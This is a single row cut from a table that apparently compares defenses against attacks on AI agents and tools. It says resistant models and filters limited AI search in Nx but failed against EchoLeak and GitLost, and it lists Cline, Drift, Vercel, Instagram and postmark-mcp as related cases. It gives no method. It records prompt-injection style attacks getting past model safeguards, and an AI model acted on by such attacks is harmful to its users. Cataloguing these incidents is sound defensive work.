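| Resistant models and filters | Limited the AI search in Nx; failed against EchoLeak and GitLost | Cline, if the likely account is correct | Drift; Vercel; Instagram; postmark-mcp |
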